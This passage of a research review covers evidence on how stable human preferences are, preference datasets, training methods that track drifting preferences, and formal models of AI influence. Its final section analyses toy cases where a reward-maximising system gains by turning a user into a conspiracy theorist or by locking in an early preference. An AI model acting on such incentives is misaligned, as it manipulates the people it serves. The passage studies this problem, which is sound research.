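More awkwardly, the average correlation between any two measures was only 0.17, and between different kinds of measure it was around 0.1 or lower. Poor reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in these correlations, so more precise measurement would probably not raise them much, and the measures may capture different things.

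*Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) reviewed earlier retests and added new ones from rural Paraguay, which spanned almost a decade. Survey answers about social preferences were quite stable, but experimental measures of risk, time and social preferences were not. The correlation over time for experimentally measured risk aversion was close to zero.

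Some other studies found more stability. *Measuring time and risk preferences* reports that two choice tasks were reliable and that people's results were remarkably stable over time, so tasks don't always perform badly. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2018), in *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, found high stability in the aggregate between 2013 and 2015. Aggregate stability is a weaker result, however, because an average can stay the same while individuals change in opposite directions.

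Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, concludes that risk preferences are persistent and moderately stable. The paper explains that psychologists call a trait stable if people keep their ranks relative to one another, even if the whole group shifts. A retest correlation, like the $\phi$ test, therefore misses any change that affects everyone equally.

A rater's choice between two AI answers is more like a lottery task than a self-description, because it is concrete and depends on the particular options. If the pattern for risk carries over, Alice's descriptions of the answers she generally likes will be steadier than her individual choices, but may not predict them well. The parallel is limited, because judging a chatbot's answer involves neither money nor odds.

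### Repeated choices between hypothetical options

Surveys of willingness to pay resemble AI feedback more closely. Economists use them to value things without a market price, such as a beach, by asking people to choose between imaginary policies with different costs. Like most raters, respondents judge specific options they will probably never receive.

In *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management*, Matthews, Scarpa and Marsh asked recent visitors to a New Zealand peninsula to rank six options for dealing with beach erosion, and repeated the survey twice within six months. The ranges of plausible values for willingness to pay overlapped between surveys, but the statistical models of people's choices differed significantly each time, even after allowing for changes in how randomly people chose.

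The second repetition tested two theories. According to the economist Charles Plott, people answer unfamiliar questions impulsively at first and discover what they prefer through practice, so their answers should become steadier. Other researchers hold that people construct a preference on the spot whenever someone asks, so practice need not help. The answers did not become steadier, which fits the second theory better. But Plott's theory also requires people to see the consequences of their choices, and these respondents couldn't because erosion takes years. A rater who compares two chatbot answers and moves on to the next pair doesn't see the consequences either.

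People who had felt certain of their choices in the first survey gave much more stable valuations later. Developers could easily ask raters how sure they are and give less weight to hesitant judgements, although certainty may not predict stability in judgements about chatbots as it did in valuations of beaches.

Matthews and colleagues also review earlier retests. In several studies of health care and food, people made the same choice 60–80% of the time after some weeks or months. In a study of land use, the figure was 57% after a year. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing the number of options, because someone choosing at random would repeat their choice about 17% of the time with six options and half the time with two AI answers.

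Average valuations are not always steadier than individual choices. In the land-use study, the average price people put on some features more than doubled or changed sign. Another study found no significant change in the value of protecting endangered species after 17 months. *Stability of preferences in longitudinal stated preference surveys* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from three rounds of questions about COVID-19 vaccines in nine countries. Overall consistency was high, but the weight people gave to particular features changed, and the changes differed between countries. A preference dataset could likewise remain a fair guide to which answers people like overall but go out of date on one feature, such as how cautious they want medical advice to be.

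### Cohort replacement

Because adults change so little, Edelmann and colleagues think most change in a population's culture more likely comes from cohort replacement. For example, a country of 100 adults might have four generations of 25, in which 5, 10, 15 and 20 people, from oldest to youngest, want AI assistants to speak informally. Twenty years later, nobody has changed their mind, but the oldest generation has died and a new one has grown up, in which 20 of the 25 want informality. Support has risen from 50% to 65% ($10 + 15 + 20 + 20 = 65$ of 100 adults).

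Now suppose that a developer hired all 100 people as raters at the start and never replaced any of them. The stored judgements still show 50% support. If the developer asks the 75 surviving raters again, each gives the same answer as before, so the check finds no outdated labels. Support among the survivors is 45 out of 75, or 60%, which is higher only because the oldest raters are gone and is still below the public's 65%. The dataset therefore records its raters' views accurately but understates support among the people who now use the system.

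Hiring 100 new raters would produce the right total but hide the reason for the change. The developer might conclude that people had come to prefer informality and switch every long-standing user to it, including those who have always disliked it. It would be better to keep some raters and add new ones each year. Repeated answers from the old raters show whether individuals are changing, and comparing them with the newcomers shows how far the population's preferences have moved away from theirs.

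An AI product's user base can turn over in less than twenty years. If a chatbot's first users are programmers and two years later most are schoolchildren, its users' average preferences can change a lot even if no individual's preferences do.

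## What preference datasets record about time

Unless a dataset records who made each judgement and when, a developer cannot tell whether judgements changed because raters changed their minds or because new raters joined. Some datasets of judgements about chatbot answers keep dates or rater identities, but the same person almost never judges the same answer three times, as a test for lasting change requires.

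### Datasets without dates

The training records in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, two popular public preference datasets, contain only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, compares answers by how helpful and harmless they are. UltraFeedback's judgements come from an AI model, so it cannot show how people's preferences change. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the more widely used datasets lack the repeated items or dates needed to check raters' consistency.

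Missing dates can lead a model to the wrong answer. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 votes between answers A and B in the first half of a year, and 800 favour A. In the second half, only 400 of another 1,000 votes favour A. A has 60% of the pooled votes, so a Bradley–Terry model puts A ahead by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points. Yet 60% of people now prefer B, and a model fitted to the second half alone would put B ahead by the same amount. If people kept voting as they did in the second half, the pooled votes would take another full year to reach a tie ($800 + 3 \times 400 = 2{,}000$ of 4,000 votes).

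Response noise cannot explain this fall, because random errors pull the recorded share towards 50% but don't push it past 50% unless raters choose their less-preferred answer more than half the time. So the raters, their questions or their preferences must have changed. A developer whose data has no dates would see only a 60% share that looks steady.

With dated votes, a developer could give recent ones more weight. But if most individual changes revert, as they did in the panel surveys, discounting old votes loses information. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) tests a training method for drifting preferences, but it had to create the drift artificially. In one test, it assigned training examples at random to 100 time steps and labelled the early ones with one reward model's preferences and the later ones with another's.

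Dates would still reveal little about people's values in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, because the two answers in a pair seldom differ in the values they express. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, used GPT-4o to classify whether texts from both datasets support, oppose or stay neutral on subjects such as immigration and the death penalty. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style. (The "drift" in their title is a change in a model's stances during training, not a change in people.)

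Training on these pairs therefore barely changed the models' stances, which came mostly from earlier training on example answers. Bhatia and colleagues then built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they labelled the supportive answers as preferred, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs without a separate reward model, raised a small Llama model's average probability of supporting immigration by 53 percentage points. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a reward model and penalises movement away from the starting model, left it unchanged. Preference training can therefore change a model's stances, but it needs pairs whose answers take opposing positions and a method that allows the model to move away from its starting point.

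If public opinion on immigration moved, for example, a new batch of ratings on similar pairs would therefore barely record the change, because raters would mostly be choosing between a longer and a shorter statement of the same view. A developer who wanted to update the model's stances would do better to look at the example answers, which also go out of date. WildChat, one collection of such answers, contains real conversations with GPT-3.5. About 72% of the relevant texts in it were neutral, and 62% of a sample of those neutral texts were refusals, so a new model trained on them learns the older model's caution. The finding covers small models and contested public issues. Pairs that differ in tone or length can still record changes in which tone or length people prefer.

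### Datasets that keep track of people

PRISM links each rating to the person who gave it. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,500 people from 75 countries filled in a survey in 2023, wrote a few sentences about how they wanted AI to behave, and then talked with a selection of 21 language models. They scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which produced 68,371 ratings.

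In September 2025, 530 of the participants took part again. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, but 92% agreed that their 2023 statement still reflected their preferences. The researchers showed them the old statement first, which encourages agreement. When given the chance to edit it, 46.8% did. The average edit was about 121 characters, which Kirk and colleagues call small, though it is enough for an extra sentence. When the researchers grouped the wishes by theme, they found that only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

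The returning participants compared four models blind, including one trained on everybody's 2023 ratings, but they didn't rate their old answers again. They picked the trained model's first answer in 28.5% of trials and the untrained version's in 22.0%, so the two-year-old ratings were still useful. However, the trained model's longer answers explained much of its advantage. People could have kept preferring long answers while their other preferences changed considerably.

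Other datasets collect a lot of data from each person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces *Community Alignment*, a dataset in which 3,603 paid annotators in five countries had a median of 26 conversations each. This helps a developer learn individual tastes, but only asking the same questions again can show how steady those tastes are.

PRISM contains some accidental repeats because people typed the same thing more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in which one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of them, about 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and in 44 of those the text was identical. One person typed "Hello" three times, got the same greeting back each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classify more than half of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, since people are unlikely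 to have a firm opinion about a greeting. Some of the variation may also come from the slider, which hid the numbers and made it hard to repeat a score.

Averaging may not remove such inconsistency. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters weren't necessarily right, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

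Researchers have rarely set out to have people judge the same AI answers twice, and the studies that do this are small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Judgements that one answer was only slightly better were so unreliable that the researchers left them out of their tests. People may be this inconsistent even without a three-day gap. In PRISM-X, participants scored and ranked conversations in the same sitting, but they ranked their highest-scored conversation first in only 68.8% of trials.

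### Rising standards in arena votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024. A log released in August 2024 contains 1.8 million votes and is unusually good for detecting drift because each vote has a time and a code derived from the voter's network address.

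Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, kept only the 1.26 million votes between models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters became harder to please, but their ranking of the models stayed much the same. Among those who picked a winner, the stronger model won just as often in August 2024 as in January, though its share had fallen in 2023, when there were few votes.

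New voters explain only part of this. Within individual codes that appear over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Codes correspond only roughly to people, since an office may share one address and one person may use several. The log omits the conversations' text, so harder questions remain a possible cause, though the share also rose on easy English prompts.

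Chen and colleagues think that better models raised people's expectations. If so, AI progress changed what people wanted from AI, even though no single system aimed to change it. They could test whether expectations rise immediately, because the site, not the voter, chooses which models appear. Voters who had just seen a stronger model were no harsher on the next pair. Slow adaptation over months could still be the cause, but there is no comparable way to test that with the log.

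If raters' standards rise equally for both answers in a pair, a Bradley–Terry model is unaffected, so datasets of pairwise choices are neither distorted by this drift nor able to record it. Thumbs-up ratings and PRISM's slider scores can shift with the standard. A developer who sees approval of an unchanged assistant fall may wrongly conclude that the assistant has got worse, or may pool old and new labels that mean different things. Developers can correct for the drift by keeping some old models in the comparison. When Chen and colleagues estimated the drift from other unchanged models and subtracted it, the average model's trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

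A later Arena release, described in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), does include the conversations. It contains 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. Researchers can use the text to check whether prompts became harder, but three months is a short time to see preferences drift. The votes are also anonymous, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) could group voters only by the language of their prompts.

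### Who should get the kidney

Much better repeated measurements exist for choices about which patient should receive a kidney. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between two imaginary patients when only one kidney was available. Each patient had eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependents, drinking habits and past crimes. Researchers have proposed using judgements like these to guide AI systems that help allocate organs.

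Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five. The sessions were about two days apart, over up to two weeks, and each had 60 comparisons. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

For each repeated comparison, Keswani and colleagues measured how often each person chose the patient they usually rejected. This response instability averaged between 6% and 20%, depending on the comparison. It was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. People were less consistent when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients about equally and when they took longer to answer, so the closeness of the choice explains the instability better than haste does.

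The six repeated comparisons reveal little about how people weigh the features in general. The researchers therefore fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session, and had the models from two sessions judge 10,000 random pairs of patients. Model stability is their agreement, corrected for chance:

$$MS = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

Here $p_{obs}$ is the share of pairs on which the two models agree and $p_{exp}$ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 85% of pairs and chance would give 50%, the stability is 0.7. Stability tended to be lower for sessions further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

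Splitting people at the median on each measure gives four groups:

| | Stable models | Unstable models |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable answers** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Unstable answers** | 55 people | 153 people |

The people with stable answers came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. The 55 with unstable answers but stable models used many features throughout and hardly changed how they weighed them. The 153 who were unstable on both measures also used many features, but they kept changing the weights and answered faster than the 55. The split may partly reflect attendance, because the formula adds up the stability of neighbouring sessions, and someone who came to three sessions has fewer terms than someone who came to five.

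Keswani and colleagues point out that a growing reliance on one feature could mean that people were tired or that they had worked out what they cared about, and the choices look the same in both cases.

Instability also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's answers, error rates were up to 16 percentage points higher for the 153 than for the 147 who were stable on both measures. The gap was 5 points with a single GPT-2 model trained on everyone's answers, but that model did worse for all four groups. For the 153, models trained on a single session also became less accurate over later sessions in three of four tests.

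*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, had fewer people and more sessions. It analysed 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On three contested comparisons in the larger experiment, they did so 86–88% of the time. Only five of the 52 never contradicted themselves. A pop-up asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases, so misclicks probably explain little of the instability.

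### How much could be noise

The formula for how often a Bradley–Terry judge contradicts themselves also applies to someone who always favours the same patient but errs independently with probability $e$ at each sitting. Their answers at two sittings disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, so an error rate of 10% produces 18% disagreement and an error rate of 20% produces 32%, even though their preference never changes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 32% disagreement after three days, which is what an error rate of 20% would give. The comparison is rough because people could also rate two answers as about the same.

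Response instability in the kidney study measures how often a person departs from their usual answer, not how often their answers differ between two sittings. For someone who only errs at random, it is therefore close to $e$, and the reported 6–20% would correspond to roughly 11–32% disagreement between two sittings. Mistaking the 20% for disagreement between sittings would give an error rate of about 11% instead of about 20%.

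The measure also understates how erratic the least steady people are, because it works out their usual answer from the same few choices it then compares with that answer. Someone who chose by coin toss all six times would depart from their more frequent answer about 34% of the time on average, not 50%.

Noise could also account for much of the gap in prediction errors. If someone departs from their own rule one time in five, even a perfect model of the rule will mispredict a fifth of their answers. Since the researchers grouped people by how unstable their answers were, some gap between the groups was bound to appear.

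Models fitted to a person's answers in different sessions can differ even if the person hasn't changed their mind. Boerstler and colleagues tested this with simulated participants who applied a fixed ranking of the features and never made a mistake. Models fitted to different sessions of these participants agreed on only about 88% of pairs, because a session has too few answers to recover the rule exactly. For real people the figure was about 80%, and Boerstler and colleagues conclude that people change how they decide from one session to the next. However, a real person with a fixed rule and occasional errors would also fall below 88%, so the gap between the two figures is an upper limit on the effect of changed minds. Adding errors to the simulated participants, at the rate seen in the repeated comparisons, would give a fairer baseline.

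Independent errors do not become more common with time, though, and some results in the larger study worsened. Models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart. For the 153 least stable people, the error rate of models trained on the first session rose by roughly four percentage points over the later sessions. These effects are small and could come from practice or boredom, but pure noise should not produce them.

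The design allows a sharper test, which others can run because Keswani and colleagues have made their data public. Each repeated comparison appears twice in a session, so one can compare how often people disagree with themselves within a session, minutes apart, and between sessions, days apart. If people only make independent errors, the two rates should match. If they disagree with themselves more across days, something that affected their answers lasted at least as long as a session. This could be a new view of who deserves a kidney or a bad mood that evening.

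## Training methods that follow changing preferences

When a dataset records dates, a developer can give older judgements less weight in training. The most developed method for this is a small change to direct preference optimisation (DPO).

### Giving old comparisons less weight

DPO can skip the reward model because, as Lambert explains, one can express the probability of a human choice in terms of the language model itself. An answer's score is how much more probable the answer has become since this stage of training began. For a chosen answer $a$ and a rejected answer $a'$, the difference in scores is

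$$h = \tau\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(a')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a')}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the current model gives the answer to the prompt, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before training, and a larger $\tau$ keeps the model closer to where it started. The Bradley–Terry formula turns $h$ into the chance that a judge picks $a$, which is $\sigma(h) = 1/(1+e^{-h})$. DPO then makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising

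$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log\sigma(h_i)$$

Each training step raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and the update is largest for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. Suppose 80% of judges prefer answer A to answer B, $\tau$ is 1, and the model is initially equally likely to give either. The loss is lowest when the model is four times as likely to give A as B, because $\sigma(\ln 4) = 0.8$.

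*Right Now, Wrong Then* introduces non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), which multiplies each comparison's term by a weight that shrinks with age:

$$\mathcal{L}_{NS} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma(h_i)$$

Here $T$ is the present time step, $t_i$ is the time step in which the judge made comparison $i$, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. The newest comparisons have a weight of 1. With weekly steps and a discount of 0.95, a comparison ten weeks older has a weight of 0.60, and one a year older has a weight of 0.07. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

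Take again the two answers whose votes switched from 80% for A to 40%. Suppose support had stood at 80% for years and votes arrive at a steady rate. With a weekly discount of 0.95, the old votes still hold $0.95^k$ of the total weight $k$ weeks after the switch, so the estimated support for A is $0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.95^k$. That is 64% after ten weeks, and it falls below 50% only after about 27. (With just half a year of old votes, as in the original example, it takes about 23 weeks, against 78 if the developer pools everything.)

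With a faster discount, changes in preference show up sooner, but the estimate rests on fewer comparisons. The last column below gives the approximate chance that the discounted votes put the less popular answer ahead. It is calculated for another, hypothetical pair of answers that gets only two votes a week, where 60% of people have always preferred the same answer.

| Weekly discount | Weeks until A falls below 50% | Equally weighted weeks of votes that would be as precise | Chance of a false reversal |
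|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 69 | 99 | under 1% |
| 0.95 | 27 | 39 | 4% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 9 | 19% |

The right discount depends on how fast preferences are drifting, which developers rarely know in advance. *Right Now, Wrong Then* proves a bound on regret for a simplified class of models when the discount suits the drift. Regret here is how far the trained model falls short of the best possible model by the standards people hold now. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is at most proportional to $d\,B^{1/2}n^{-1/4}$, where $d$ is the number of features, $B$ is a limit on the total drift and $n$ is the number of comparisons. If the total drift stays the same, halving this bound takes sixteen times as many comparisons, while halving the standard bounds for fixed preferences takes four times as many.

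But the theorem also assumes a roughly constant number of comparisons per time step, so a larger dataset covers a longer period, in which preferences can drift further. If preferences drift at a steady rate, the total drift $B$ grows in proportion to the number of comparisons $n$, and the bound gets worse as data accumulates. The bound improves only if $B$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, as it would if people changed their minds and then settled.

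### Tests with manufactured drift

Besides switching from one reward model's labels to another's, the researchers simulated preference drift using differences in opinion between countries. They took survey questions on global issues and labelled the first third of 100 time steps with American opinion and the last third with German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion, blending the two gradually in between. They kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. A small Llama 2 model trained with NS-DPO then picked the currently preferred answer to new questions more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Writing the time step into the prompt so that the model could learn the trend made no meaningful difference.

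In another test, the labels shifted gradually from favouring helpful answers to favouring safe ones, and NS-DPO beat DPO by over 10 points. When the labels switched suddenly, the gap reached 20 points if the switch came late and reversed more than 70% of them. The two methods did about equally well when the switch reversed fewer labels or when there was no drift, so discounting older data did little harm in these tests.

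For the tests with helpful and safe answers, however, the researchers set the discount using a formula that includes the date of the switch, which nobody knows for real users. A purely mathematical test is more reassuring, because accuracy stayed above 80% for any discount from 0.5 to 0.97. That test also included a cruder method, which discards everything older than a cut-off. This method ended up about as accurate but took longer to train and depended more on choosing the cut-off well.

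A single discount also reduces the weight of every judgement at the same rate. The panel surveys found lasting change in views on gay rights and almost none on many other subjects, and preferences about AI answers may change just as unevenly. If people's taste in tone changes within months but their wish for careful medical advice does not change, a discount fast enough for tone discards good evidence about medical advice.

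### Following one user at a time

NS-DPO produces one model for everybody, including people whose own preferences have not moved. Online personalisation instead keeps a separate estimate for each user and revises it after every interaction. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, do this for summaries of product reviews. Their system sorts review sentences into ten themes and gives each user a set of weights $w_k$, one per theme, that add up to 1. It picks sentences that fit the weights, has a language model turn them into a summary, and receives a score from 0 to 1. Then it updates each weight:

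$$w_k^{\text{new}} \propto w_k\, e^{\eta \tilde{f} z_k}$$

Here $z_k$ is the share of the summary's evidence that concerned theme $k$, $\tilde{f}$ is how far the score was above or below the user's usual score, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose two themes have equal weights, the summary was entirely about durability, the score was 0.4 above the user's usual score, and $\eta$ is 1. The weight on durability then rises from 50% to about 60%. Every theme keeps a minimum weight, because multiplication could never raise a weight of zero.

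To test the system on drift, Roy and colleagues simulated a user whose interest moved gradually from theme 6 to theme 5. A version that always chose the sentences with the best estimated fit recovered poorly because it kept showing evidence about the old interest and so learned little about the new one, which is a form of lock-in on the system's side. A version that chose sentences with some randomness lagged behind the user but gradually shifted its weights to theme 5. To detect changes in preferences, a system therefore has to show people some things it does not predict they will like.

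This design lowers both the learning rate and the randomness over time, so it should respond more slowly to a change in a user's second year than to one in the first month. Roy and colleagues also prove a regret bound that grows with the amount of drift, but they state that it does not show that the system recovers anyone's true preferences. Their study with 61 people supports the summaries more than the tracking. Participants preferred summaries written for a given scenario to generic ones in 69.9% of comparisons, but nobody's interests changed during the study.

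### Detecting drift and updating memory

Other systems try to decide whether a change has happened before they act on it. Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *WASP*, give each user a small set of extra model weights and compare how well the model predicts the user's new behaviour with and without them. When the personalised model does worse than the general one, a running total of "surprise" goes up:

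$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the surprise in the latest batch of interactions, and it is negative when the personalised model predicts well. The system updates the user's weights once $S_t$ reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 1, an unusual evening that adds 0.6 doesn't trigger an update if ordinary days then bring the total back down, but two such evenings in a row do. This is a sensible way to filter response noise, though in the tests a threshold of 0.25, which lets more noise through, did slightly better than 1.

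To test revision, Xie and colleagues invented users who liked or disliked four film genres and then reversed some of these tastes. WASP predicted the reversed tastes perfectly and got 99.7% right on genres that the update had not mentioned. A model that read the user's whole history scored 50% on the reversed tastes, no better than guessing. But it scored only 60% on tastes that the user had just confirmed, so its main difficulty was using the history at all. WASP had also trained on 96,000 similar episodes in which the newest ratings of these genres were always right, so it could succeed by learning to rely on the newest ratings. That rule would work badly for a user whose latest ratings sometimes reflect a passing mood.

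*SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses reviews and research abstracts in date order. The method scores each new piece by how badly the personalised model predicts it, adds a bonus if the general model rates it as well formed, and updates the personalised model only on the highest-scoring pieces. This did 8% better than learning from every piece. The bonus screens out gibberish, but a well-written review of a gift for a nephew would still look like a new interest. On most measures, people's writing changed over time by two to seven times as much as random samples of the same person's work differed from each other. Kim and Kim do not assume that all of this change reflects changed preferences. A researcher who moves to a new field, for example, will write different abstracts even if their tastes stay the same.

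Assistants can also keep written notes about their users. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with simulated users who asked for things like a favourite drink, then swapped each user's preferences for new ones. Agents that could ask questions only before acting got 54% of household tasks right before the swap and 36% after it, which was worse than having no memory. Their notes showed no uncertainty about the old preferences, so the agents didn't ask about them. Agents that also accepted corrections after acting got 71% right before the swap and 69% after it.

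Corrections help only if people give them, but users may just mention a new job and leave the assistant to infer how their preferences have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six-month histories in which a life event changes a simulated user's preferences, but the conversation about the event never states the new ones. On multiple-choice questions with five options, the best of 25 leading models scored 52.8%, and all 25 chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong answers. The benchmark kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, so the scores understate everyday performance. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 points.

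### Why the preference changed

In nearly all of these tests, the researchers introduced the preference change themselves, so it was real, clear and permanent. Such tests reward a system for following the latest evidence but seldom penalise it for reacting to noise. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) is a partial exception, because about 10% of its simulated users never change, which allows it to detect false alarms. Distinguishing noise from real change matters for an agent that rewrites its notes after every correction. If a user has a settled favourite but asks for something else 10% of the time, an agent that follows the latest request will mispredict the next one 18% of the time, compared with 10% for an agent that sticks to the favourite.

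Data on real behaviour avoids the need for scripted preference changes, but it doesn't show what users actually prefer. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) sorted 1,554 records of people's engagement with categories of content and found that 77% showed repeated interest and 13% showed fading interest. A drop in engagement can have different causes, since someone who stops reading about mortgages may have lost interest or bought a house.

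More data of the same kind would not settle such cases because, as Keswani and colleagues argue, choices alone cannot show how or why people changed. So every method here would treat a thumbs-up from Alice the same way, whichever of the three explanations was correct.

Methods that follow drift will also follow changes the assistant caused. Discounting makes this worse because it reduces the weight of judgements from before the product's launch, which are the only ones the product cannot have influenced. With a weekly discount of 0.95 and steady data, those judgements hold at most 7% of the weight a year after launch. Ordinary pooling adapts slowly when people change, but for the same reason it preserves more evidence of what they wanted before.

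When an assistant detects a change, it could get the missing information by asking Alice what happened and asking again in a few weeks. The first question can reveal the doctor's news, and the result from *HorizonBench* suggests that models make good use of information that is stated plainly. The second helps to separate noise from lasting change, as three waves do in a panel survey. Li and colleagues also released data on how people's preferences change. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants rated 52 everyday preferences in seven surveys and explained changes in writing. After 17.5% of planned events, such as a new experience, at least two of six related preferences had moved by three or more points on a seven-point scale. That figure includes noise because it rests on one rating before the event and one after, but the seven rounds of general ratings would allow a proper test of which changes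 last.

People's explanations are imperfect evidence, though. Keswani and colleagues asked participants to describe how they chose between kidney patients, and the descriptions did not always match the models fitted to their choices. Changes caused by the AI are even harder to detect from explanations. Alice could truthfully answer that she has stopped worrying about food, and say so again a month later, without knowing that the assistant's reassurance was the reason.

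## Formal models of systems that can change what people want

None of the training methods described so far accounts for the assistant's effect on Alice. To work out when a system gains by changing someone's preferences, we need a model in which its actions can affect those preferences. Carroll and colleagues built such a model and used it to compare eight ways of scoring a system whose user's preferences may change.

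### A decision process with a changing judge

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in a state $s$ and the system takes an action $a$. The world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on $s$ and $a$, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The aim is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score over a horizon of $H$ steps.

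The dynamic reward Markov decision process adds a person to this picture. The person is in a cognitive state $\theta$ (theta), which covers everything in them that affects how they judge the system, including beliefs and moods. Each action can move both the world and the person, with probabilities

$$P(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which also scores steps that happen while the person is in a different state. For example, Alice can say today what she thinks of an assistant ordering her burgers next year, when she may want them. One step can therefore have as many scores as there are cognitive states Alice could be in.

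If some policy is best according to all of these reward functions, the differences between them need not matter. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" defines influence by comparison with a system that always does nothing. The natural reward evolution is the set of probabilities of the different paths a person's cognitive state could take under that system. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities, and a training objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it does so. This definition includes accidental influence. For example, training a system to act as randomly as possible would create an influence incentive if random behaviour happened to change people. Earlier researchers mostly used a narrower definition, which covers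 only cases where changing the person is a means to a higher score.

One could try to avoid a new formal model by treating the person's mind as part of the world and using a single reward function for the whole. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible once someone has decided how to score a complete history of events, but someone still has to make that decision. The most natural single function scores each step by the person's state at that step, which is risky.

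### Bob and Derek

Bob uses a system that can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and he goes back to his old self when the system does nothing. He scores the two actions as follows:

| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob's original judgement** | −100 | 10 |
| **His judgement as a conspiracy theorist** | 100 | −100 |

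The original Bob never wants to see such content, even if he comes to believe it, while the other Bob always wants to see it, even if he stops believing it. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system scores each step by what Bob thinks at the time. Doing nothing for $H$ steps scores $10H$. Showing him the content at every step scores $-100$ on the first step and 100 on each later step, for a total of $100(H-1)-100$. Over two steps, showing the content totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and the gap grows by 90 with each further step. So from three steps on, the best policy under this scoring is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objected at the start.

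Scoring everything by Bob's initial judgement would protect him here. But if Bob already believes the conspiracies when he first uses the system, it will keep showing him the content. If he recovers by chance, its best policy is to convert him again. This is lock-in, and it depends entirely on what Bob believed when the developer recorded his preferences.

Such a system can still have reason to change the person, even though later preferences never enter its score. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he does become a poet, he will hate it and rate every step at −10. An assistant that serves Derek's initial preferences gets him to write and then encourages him forever, because he initially wanted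 to be a poet whether or not it made him happy. In satisfying those preferences, the assistant also changes them. The best policy would be the same even if his later misery were a thousand times worse, because the assistant's score ignores it.

### How far ahead the system plans

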